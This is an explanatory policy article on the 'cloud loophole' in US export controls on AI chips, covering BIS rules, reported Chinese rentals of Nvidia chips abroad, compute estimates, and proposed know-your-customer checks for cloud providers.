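# The cloud loophole in US export controls on AI chips

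## What is the cloud loophole, and who drew attention to it?

US export controls limit who may buy the most advanced AI chips, but for years they did not limit who could use them over the internet. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip without a US license could rent time on the same kind of chip in a data center abroad, send its code and data there, and download the trained model. Policy analysts call this gap the cloud loophole, or the remote-access loophole.

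INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was for example using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science, according to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report cited in Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). An exporter would have needed a license to ship those chips to INF Tech, but the company could rent them without one. Such rentals were still legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, but some no longer are. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts large rentals through overseas data centers, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

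### What the chip controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. On October 7, 2022, BIS added a license requirement for China covering advanced AI chips and computers that contain them. The rule applied to chips above a performance threshold, including Nvidia's A100, which many companies used to train AI models. It also covered foreign-made chips if their makers used US technology, software or equipment. BIS cited concerns about military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance.

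The 2022 controls depended on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could have chips delivered to its own data center in another country. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on November 17, 2023, addressed this by requiring a license for controlled chips, even for delivery to a third country, if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS would review applications from these buyers with a presumption of denial. It also extended the license requirement to more destinations, but there it presumed approval for buyers with no such parent. In January 2024, for example, a seller needed a license to send top-end chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, but not to India.

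Both rules regulate the delivery of a chip to somebody. In a rental, nobody delivers a chip to the customer.

### Why renting fell outside

BIS took its position on renting out computing capacity long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models. In October 2008 an inquirer asked whether the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing", meaning the sale of computing capacity to customers who store data or run programs on the provider's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered on January 13, 2009 that the EAR did not apply, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." If the provider also sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to the customer, that would be an export.

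In the letter, BIS also settled two points that later became important. It did not regard the provider as the exporter of the customer's computed results, because the customer gets the main benefit from sending them abroad. Since the service lay outside the EAR, BIS did not require the provider to ask about the customer's nationality.

BIS kept an exception for weapons. US persons needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "US person" covers US citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the United States, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. But the inquirer had told BIS that a cloud provider cannot see what its customers run. If so, a provider would seldom know that its service was assisting weapons work.

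In November 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to software. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned foreign customers who use a program on a US server without downloading it. BIS wrote that the customer sends data in and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country and there is no basis for requiring a license, even if the customer is a foreign government. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services, after those of 2009 and 2011.

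The gap comes from the combination of these letters and the chip controls. Suppose a cloud company in Indonesia buys controlled chips. BIS's rules apply to that sale, but they allow it because neither the buyer nor its parent is headquartered in China. The chips are installed in Indonesia and stay there. A customer in Shanghai then signs a contract to use them, uploads code and data, and downloads a trained model. Because no chip has gone to Shanghai, there is no chip export for BIS to license.

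The Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations to which exporters may not send specified items without a license, also covers only deliveries, so being on it did not stop an organization from renting chips through the cloud. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), a two-part post from two Washington research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines each type of control in the EAR. The controls on items, end uses and end users apply only to goods, software and technology. The remaining restrictions, on US persons, did not cover ordinary cloud rentals to China in May 2023.

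### Two routes, and some channels that resemble them

A Chinese customer could rent chips in a third country, as INF Tech did, or inside the United States, and the two routes raise different legal problems. On the third-country route, the chip must first leave the United States or cross some other border, and BIS can regulate that transfer. Tan notes that BIS could have attached conditions on remote access to its chip export licenses but historically did not. BIS had already recognized such conditions in its 2009 letter, where it wrote that if a computer had reached a cloud provider under a license limiting who could use it remotely, the limits still applied, although the cloud service itself was outside the EAR. It then waived the limits for clouds so intermingled that no one could tell which machine a given user was on.

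The US-based route has no such moment, because selling a chip to a data center in Virginia is a domestic sale, even if a Chinese company owns the data center. CSET and CNAS gave this example in 2023, with Alibaba Cloud as the hypothetical owner. The headquarters test that BIS added that October did not change this, since it too applies only to exports, reexports and foreign transfers. However, Tan finds solid evidence of rentals in third countries and very little of rentals in the United States, and suggests that Chinese companies avoid American data centers because Washington can collect intelligence there more easily.

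Smuggling differs from the cloud loophole because it involves physically bringing a controlled chip into China without a license. This plainly violates an existing rule, and the remedy is to enforce it. Buying through subsidiaries is a way around the Entity List, which in 2023 did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries. It works less well against the chip controls, because any buyer in China needs a license for a controlled chip, whether or not it is on the list.

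Chinese companies also rent controlled chips inside China, from providers who bought them before October 2022 or have obtained them since. This is a separate issue from the cloud loophole for US policy, though it looks the same to the customer, because restrictions on data centers outside China don't affect chips already in the country. The best-known case of 2023 may well have involved chips rented inside China.

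### The iFlytek report

On March 9, 2023, the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice-recognition company, was renting access to Nvidia A100s. The US government had put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019 over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The newspaper cited "two staffers with direct knowledge of the matter", according to the extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Employees told the newspaper that renting was expensive but workable, and that a long enough rental came close to ownership, according to ForkLog's *Media*. The same article reported that SenseTime, a facial-recognition company also on the Entity List, was buying banned components through intermediaries.

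CSET and CNAS pointed out in May 2023 that the report gave no evidence that iFlytek rented its chips from a provider outside China, and most of the surrounding detail suggests the provider was inside the country. A person close to iFlytek described state-backed computing clusters that could collect Nvidia chips and rent them to blacklisted companies. An official in Zhejiang province confirmed that local authorities and companies were building such centers. Trivium China's *Hidden in the cloud* (2023), a briefing on the story, treated the providers as state-backed. The newspaper gave a price for one provider, AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai company that charged $10 an hour for eight A100s and, according to *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, had bought them before the ban.

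The newspaper also found an unnamed US company offering Chinese firms access to A100s through the cloud. An employee said the company's lawyers believed the controls did not apply, and they were right under the law at the time. The newspaper named no customer, so this is evidence only that the company offered access.

People in Washington still took the story to be about the cloud. William Reinsch and Margot Putnam of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, wrote in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* that no license was needed to rent cloud services. They weighed several ways to require one, but did not ask where iFlytek's provider was. They thought restricting particular end users was the most practical option, but warned that listed companies would keep changing their names.

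### The argument of Fist, Heim and Schneider

Tim Fist of CNAS, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, brought the issue to a wider audience. They published *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) in Foreign Policy on June 21. Schneider reprinted it on July 11 as *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*. In a new introduction, he wrote that anyone could buy banned Nvidia chips on a Chinese shopping app and rent A100s from Alibaba's cloud.

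They argue that because manufacturers make advanced chips by the million and a chip fits in a shoebox, smuggling could supply enough of them even for a supercomputer. Most Chinese technology companies, they add, use chips through cloud services anyway, and nobody screens those services for blacklisted customers. They see "little practical difference" between importing a chip and using one remotely. Yet in June 2023 remote use was legal for everyone, including iFlytek. They think the United States has one advantage, which is that the uses that worry them most, such as training a large language model or running ballistic simulations, need thousands of chips working for weeks, and activity on that scale is hard to hide.

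Most of the article's evidence concerns smuggling. It cites reporting on the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, on SenseTime, and on small traders who brought chips in through neighboring countries. It also cites an estimate that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China, though that figure does not show how they got there. Its evidence on the cloud consists of the iFlytek report, the fact that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out restricted chips, and Nvidia's stated plans to offer cloud supercomputing in China. iFlytek is the only cloud customer it names, and it leaves out the caveat about where iFlytek's provider was. The word "evading" in the headline fits the smugglers, but by the article's own account the renters were breaking no rule.

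Fist, Heim and Schneider propose a register of controlled chips and random inspections to counter smuggling. Sellers would report each chip's unique ID and buyer to BIS, along with any resale or loss, and inspectors would check whether a random sample of chips is in the registered locations. The three estimate that 5,000 inspections a year would cost less than $5 million and give more than 90 percent confidence that no supercomputer-scale smuggling was taking place.

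A simplified calculation helps explain why so few checks might be enough. If a share *p* of all chips is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5,000 checks, that chance reaches 90 percent when *p* is about 0.00046, which is roughly one chip in 2,200, or 2,300 chips in a stock of five million. This result holds only if the register is truthful and inspectors cannot be fooled by a borrowed or relabeled chip.

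They wanted cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who their customers are, with the strictest screening for anyone using thousands of controlled chips at once. They opposed cutting off all Chinese customers, because those customers could turn to non-US providers, over whom, they wrote, the United States had "no viable way" to impose controls. They preferred to keep the business with American companies, where the chips stay on US soil and a provider can treat one customer differently from another, which isn't possible with exported chips.

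This defense of renting fits the US-based route. It is much weaker for a foreign-owned data center in Indonesia or Malaysia, where the United States can't police the chip or the provider as it could at home. The rentals documented since then have been in data centers of this kind. For foreign providers, the paper suggested that the United States could put end-use controls on chips sold to Chinese cloud companies with data centers abroad if those companies refused to cooperate. Four months later, BIS's headquarters test placed much the same restriction on them, and the November 2026 rule also works through chip sales.

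### The case against a general cutoff

Fist had already made part of this argument in the CSET and CNAS post. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, credit the post's second part to Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise, Emily Weinstein and Timothy Fist, and that part uses "we" for the writers of both parts. The post and the Foreign Policy article agree, but they are therefore not the work of two independent teams.

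The first part, dated May 16, 2023, advises against denying every user in China cloud access to controlled chips, mostly for legal reasons. The only basis it identifies in the EAR for such a ban is the US-person rules, which a foreign provider could escape by taking Americans off its China sales team. Foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies do not count as US persons either, though their American employees do. No other country had an equivalent rule, so US companies would bear most of the burden. Because providers had no duty to find out where their customers were, BIS could hold them liable only if it discovered afterwards that they had known. The first part adds that Chinese companies might reach similar total performance by combining larger numbers of weaker, uncontrolled chips.

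The second part, published in June 2023, examines a narrower option: barring US providers from serving China's military, security and intelligence services, whether or not the chips involved are advanced. The legal basis for this was firmer, because in December 2022 Congress had explicitly empowered BIS to restrict US persons' support for such services abroad, though BIS had not yet written the power into the EAR. But it would be hard to tell which customers the ban covered. Because China's policy of military-civil fusion ties civilian technology to military needs, the authors thought it "nearly impossible" to be confident that any Chinese company is purely commercial.

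Their legal analysis is correct for the rental service itself, but it understates what BIS could do about third countries because it omits the condition BIS can attach to the chips before the service begins. They conclude, for example, that a French-owned data center in Indonesia is beyond US control unless Americans take part in the sale. But the data center still has to obtain chips, and BIS could attach a condition to those chips.

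When BIS issued the headquarters test in October 2023, it also invited public comments on infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS), the renting of raw computing power on which customers run their own software, and on its use to develop large AI models (Baker McKenzie 2023). In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan replied that providers can already see and limit how much computing each customer uses, because they bill for it. CSET (2024) advised against restricting US providers. In its view, the headquarters test had removed the most worrying channel, Chinese-owned data centers abroad, and few Chinese companies were likely to want American cloud services while the chips they had at home were not far behind. It expected demand to rise if the performance gap grew. It also acknowledged that US and other foreign providers could still rent to Chinese customers,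 and that training frontier models this way on a large scale would undermine the purpose of the controls. As of January 2024, it had found little public evidence of such training.

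## How much have Chinese firms rented, and is it a reason to control renting?

Since CSET's January 2024 assessment, journalists have reported single rentals of up to 36,000 chips. Two estimates from 2026 put the likely total between 670,000 and about a million chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. Both estimates are rough, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese customers rent inside the United States.

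### Reported rentals

The largest rental with a reported chip count is in Malaysia, where ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a provider called Aolani Cloud, according to press reports cited in a House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party report on China's AI supply chain. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, about twenty-five times the value of the hardware Aolani had before the deal, which suggests Aolani was building for ByteDance rather than renting out spare capacity.

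Tan writes that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200s. That is more than six times as many chips as INF Tech's 2,300 in Indonesia, which are also from the Blackwell generation.

The reports on Alibaba give a region and a purpose but no number of chips. The Committee cites a report that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers to access Nvidia chips. It describes Chinese technology companies training their best models abroad on US chips and using domestic chips at home largely for inference, the less demanding work of running finished models. TechSpot wrote in 2025 that leasing from foreign-owned data centers had become a central way for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia hardware within the rules.

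Chinese state-linked bodies have sought much smaller amounts. About two years after the first chip controls, Reuters examined more than 50 tender documents in Chinese public databases and found at least 11 state-linked entities seeking restricted US technology or cloud services. According to Hale's *Chinese firms are gaining access to top US technology and AI*, four named Amazon Web Services as the provider, though they went through local intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan ($28,000) for servers with A100 and H100 chips. That sum would rent eight A100s for about four months at the $10 an hour AI-Galaxy charged for them in 2023. Tan places these cases in third countries, but Hale does not say where the servers were, so some may have been in the United States.

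Renters also have to get their data to the chips. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data for use on Nvidia servers that the engineers' employer rented there. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the reports (Fortune, 2025). If the account is right, moving the data was inconvenient but not much of an obstacle.

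Chinese developers have also been negotiating for Nvidia's newer Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to a report that Tom's Hardware summarized. These talks don't show that anyone signed a contract.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest case by money and the one where legal renting is hardest to tell apart from suspected smuggling. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023. Reuters reviewed 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record $13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion) in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

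Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which suggests that each system is a whole rack of chips rather than a single server. Both entries record amendments to an existing agreement to supply computing power, so the subsidiary appears to have been renting. But the records do not identify the end users or establish that Chinese companies used the chips remotely, and they contain no sign of hardware reaching China.

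Renting of this kind could still have broken the law. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China, which was not necessarily illegal but could be if done on behalf of a Chinese company. BIS's 2023 rules were meant to stop intermediaries from acquiring controlled chips for Chinese firms, and Apex's financing makes it harder to distinguish that from renting. Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies and took a pledge over some of their assets, according to a Reuters source cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business. The source said such prepayments are common between data center companies and their customers. Helping to pay for a data center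 does not make a customer the owner of its chips, but the customer might acquire a claim to them if the provider defaulted.

The smuggling allegation is separate, and no authority has publicly established it. US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected Megaspeed's Singapore site with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Bloomberg's *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* reported that the company had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centers. That gap is a reason to look for the missing chips, but it does not show where they went. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site.

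On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorized users. BIS can list a company for posing a risk, without proving a violation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex was listed by mistake. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, and the inquiry was still open in late November 2026.

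### Estimates of the total

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every source of China's computing power and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented chips are the largest category, at a little over a third of the total.

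| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

To estimate the rented share, Zakaria assigned a range of possible sizes to each known or reported project, such as an Oracle cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and projects for Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The ranges are narrow where a chip count is confirmed, as with INF Tech, and wide elsewhere. A multiplier, which is a guess, accounts for undiscovered rentals. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values from these ranges and added them up, many thousands of times. The result depends heavily on the Johor cluster and the multiplier.

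In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated the total from demand. He calculated that China's AI workloads need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that 20 percent of all Chinese chips are working at any moment, which also gives 2.8 million. The match depends on that assumption, since a share of 10 percent would give 5.6 million and a share of 30 percent would give 1.9 million. Corvino also defines the share in terms of chips China has purchased, whereas Zakaria's total includes rented ones. Without rented chips, Zakaria's total falls to about 1.8 million and no longer matches Corvino's.

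King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower limit is the sum of reported rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies rent every chip available for commercial rent worldwide. To estimate how many chips that is, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold from 2022 through 2025, then subtracted, among other things, sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the capacity that US AI labs use.

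Smuggling may be about as large as renting. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's published totals for China exclude both smuggled and rented chips, which matters when comparing American and Chinese computing power.

The largest gap in the evidence is how much Chinese firms rent through the US-based route. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. As far as King knows, they do not tell the US government either. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, some of them in data centers abroad, so every 1% they rent to Chinese customers adds 160,000. BIS did not quantify the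 problem when it announced its November 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

### The case for control

Supporters of controlling rentals argue that if the United States will not sell a chip to a Chinese company because of what the company could do with it, it should not let the company do the same thing over the internet. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. The House Select Committee wants the law to treat remote access as equivalent to an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly accepted the argument in November 2026, when it wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* that it wanted to keep companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on US chips.

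The usual reply is that renting and owning differ in ways that matter for security. Tan notes that an autonomous weapon or a battlefield system that must react in real time needs chips on the spot. A provider can also, in principle, cut off a customer. But the difference is small for training a model or analyzing intelligence, where the customer wants only the result.

Critics also doubt that the rentals are big enough to matter. Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a leading model but are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest American models, but less convincing for the kind of models that made Chinese developers competitive. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disclosed that it trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100 in arithmetic performance. If INF Tech's chips are B200s, they equal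 about 5,750 H100s and could do that much computing in about 20 days. Corvino suspects that DeepSeek's real figure was 50% higher, which would take INF Tech's chips about 30 days. Tencent's 15,000 chips would need about three days for the disclosed amount, and ByteDance's 36,000 about 31 hours. These times are idealized, because large clusters lose some efficiency, and V3 dates from December 2024. Even so, the bigger rentals are large enough for serious training.

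Zakaria raises a different doubt, that delays in sending data between China and foreign data centers probably prevent large-scale training on rented chips. This seems wrong. Delay matters between chips working on the same training run, but those chips can all be in one building in Malaysia. An engineer in Shanghai only has to send instructions and data and collect the result. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also describe the kind of training that Zakaria considers unlikely. Tom's Hardware lists more plausible practical limits. Renters may have to share capacity, and they depend on another company's construction schedule.

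The third argument for controlling renting is that it would strengthen the American position in negotiations with Beijing. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licenses for Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the Blackwells, case by case for Chinese buyers, with reported caps of 75,000 chips per customer. King noted in May 2026 that no such cap applied to renting, even for Blackwells. Supporters of control reason that a Chinese company will give up less for a licensed H200 if it can rent something better, so closing off rentals would make the licenses more valuable. Rentals may weaken the American position, but Chinese companies evidently still want chips of their own. The House Select Committee cites reports that Beijing's approvals for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could bring more than 400,000 H200s into China.

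Nvidia sees the same dependence as a commercial reason for broad access to American computing power, which it contends ties foreign developers to American technology. Supporters of control say that access also helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones and take their customers. Both effects can occur together, but they fall on different companies. Nvidia earns money from its chips whoever uses them, while American AI developers have to compete with the models built on them.

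### Revenue, intelligence and retaliation

Cloud companies would lose business if renting were controlled. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, Tan writes, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. Industry groups have resisted the Remote Access Security Act, which they see as a sweeping new power over a service that crosses borders. How much revenue cloud companies would lose depends on whether they could find other tenants. The House Select Committee argues that every H200 sold to China uses scarce parts that could have served American demand. By the same reasoning, a provider that loses a Chinese tenant while chips are scarce should be able to replace it, though perhaps not quickly if the data center was built around that one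 customer.

Renting may also help American intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese developers who rent from an American company may expose some of their work. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so. This is a reason to keep the US-based route open. It is a weaker reason to allow rentals from Malaysian or Japanese providers. If Tan is right that Chinese companies choose third countries to avoid American surveillance, the agencies gain least from those rentals, which are also the best documented.

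China could also retaliate. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, though American tariffs also played a part. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the US defense industry needs. Tan uses this episode on both sides of the debate. Washington obtained rare earths partly by suspending its rule, which shows that export controls can win concessions, but it needed the concession because China had retaliated. The episode is good evidence that retaliation is a real risk, but it helps little in judging whether a control on renting would be worthwhile.

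Some critics would therefore keep the measure in reserve. A cutoff could quickly reduce China's AI capacity in a crisis, but the United States can use it only once, and using it early would give Beijing another reason to build its own chips. However, the threat weakens as Chinese chips improve, and Tan thinks American leverage is already waning. Congress could preserve the threat by giving BIS the power to restrict rentals and letting it wait to use that power, but this would only postpone the decision on when to act.

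### Would customers turn to Chinese chips?

If customer checks make American chips expensive to operate, data centers in Southeast Asia might buy Chinese chips instead, and the region might also adopt Chinese technical standards. Whether that is a serious risk depends on how many chips China can make beyond its own needs.

Chinese production of AI chips has grown quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia there in the past year. But chip counts overstate the Chinese makers' share of computing power, because their chips are less powerful. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 0.77 times the performance of an H100. ByteDance would therefore need about 117,000 of them to match the 36,000 B200s it rents in Malaysia.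 US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, so matching this one rental would have taken more than half of its output for the year.

That official estimate may be too low. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts 1.25 million Huawei chips of two types since early 2024. Part of the difference may come from foreign manufacturing, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC unknowingly produced nearly three million components that a Chinese company diverted to Huawei. China's own factories are still short of advanced processors and of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to the House Select Committee, which supports tighter controls and has reason to stress the shortage. But Chinese companies are ordering hundreds of thousands of older American chips, which they would be unlikely to do if they had plenty of good domestic ones.

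So in 2026 a data center in Malaysia that gave up Nvidia chips could not have replaced them with Chinese ones on anything like the same scale. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because companies in the region expect to build for years, and a control that lasts until Huawei has chips to spare could push some of them toward Huawei.

Host governments have their own reasons to object, because customer checks lose them business and extend American authority over data centers on their soil. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24, 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around the controls, and that it facilitates American checks.

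## How would customer checks and the Remote Access Security Act work?

Customer checks would make cloud companies find out who is renting their chips and, in some versions, tell the government. The Remote Access Security Act would go further and let BIS require a license for the rental itself. Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026.

### Checks modeled on banking

Egan and Heim set out a detailed plan for KYC checks in October 2023. Their plan builds on the greater control that providers keep when they rent out computing power instead of selling chips. A seller cannot take back an exported chip or control how it is used, and buyers can combine individually harmless chips into a powerful system. Rented computing power is available only while the provider supplies it, so the provider can limit the largest customers, leave the rest alone, and shut off anyone at any time.

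The plan is modeled on the laws that require banks to verify their customers and report suspicious activity. Cloud providers would check customers whose total computation reaches a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. That training cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would reach it. They would have to name their directors and anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it, and explain in general terms what the computing is for. The provider would check the answers against government registries and report customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as those who are on the Entity List, have strong ties to a country of concern, or cannot explain their funding.

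These checks alone would not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power. Egan and Heim wanted BIS to require providers to get a license before selling above-threshold computing to an organization on the Entity List. For other Chinese customers, they wanted the government to learn from the checks before deciding on restrictions.

Shutting off a customer is less useful once training is finished, because the customer can download the model and keep it. A cluster as large as ByteDance's in Malaysia could in theory repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in little more than a day, which leaves a provider little time to notice and react. The checks therefore need to happen before the rental starts. Egan and Heim think this is usually feasible, since a customer who wants thousands of connected chips has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team.

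### What providers can and cannot see

Cloud companies already hold much of the information such checks need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes this information, based on interviews with commercial providers and on their privacy policies. Providers record names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses customers connect from. They know which chips a customer has reserved and for how many hours. Many also monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their machines running properly, and this data can help distinguish the training of a large model from other work. Providers normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

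A customer can fake much of the identity data, but can hardly alter the billing record of chips and hours. It could disguise a training run's power use or traffic, though this would probably slow the run down. Providers therefore have good evidence of how much computing a customer uses but weaker evidence of who the customer is. This is a problem for export controls, which depend on the customer's identity and headquarters.

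Automated methods can help identify what a customer is running. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers had mostly generated the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, so the result may not hold in a commercial data center. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

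Hidden ownership is a harder problem. A Chinese company could rent chips through a shell company in Singapore, or sublet them from an intermediary. The provider would then see a genuine contract, a valid payment and a local address. Requiring companies to disclose their owners helps only if the disclosures are true and the provider can verify them. Heim and colleagues suggest investigating the largest customers the way banks investigate risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. That is feasible because there are few such customers, but investigating every customer would be expensive.

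A customer can also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work. Banks call this practice structuring. When the law required them to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers broke their transactions into smaller ones. An AI developer could similarly train a model partly with one provider, save it, and continue with another, so that neither provider would see the full amount of computing.

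Heim and colleagues propose that providers also monitor how fast a customer uses computing power, since a very large cluster is conspicuous even over a short period. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers, though US antitrust law may restrict this among competitors. A cryptographic method might help by letting two providers identify the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would catch a developer who used the same name with both providers, but it would miss two shell companies with the same owner unless somebody had already linked them to that owner.

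Enforcement also matters. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid it.

### The January 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed mandatory checks for US IaaS providers on January 29, 2024, under two executive orders. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department to make providers verify the identity of foreign customers, to counter hackers who rent American servers. In October 2023, President Biden added a requirement to report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Biden's order drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Department could therefore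 regulate a service that BIS's advisory opinions had placed outside the EAR.

*U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the main duties. Each provider would have to run a Customer Identification Program to verify its foreign customers, and send BIS an annual certification covering itself and its foreign resellers. Providers and resellers would have to report whenever a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. BIS could also require them to restrict the accounts of foreign hackers. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* provided for exemptions from the identification program and for "special measures" against certain foreign jurisdictions or persons.

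The proposal would have gathered information about Chinese customers without banning rentals to them. A Chinese developer could have identified itself, let the provider report its training run, and continued training. The government could have cut off customers, or even a whole jurisdiction, only if there was a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that the proposal gave the government no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model just because someone might later misuse it.

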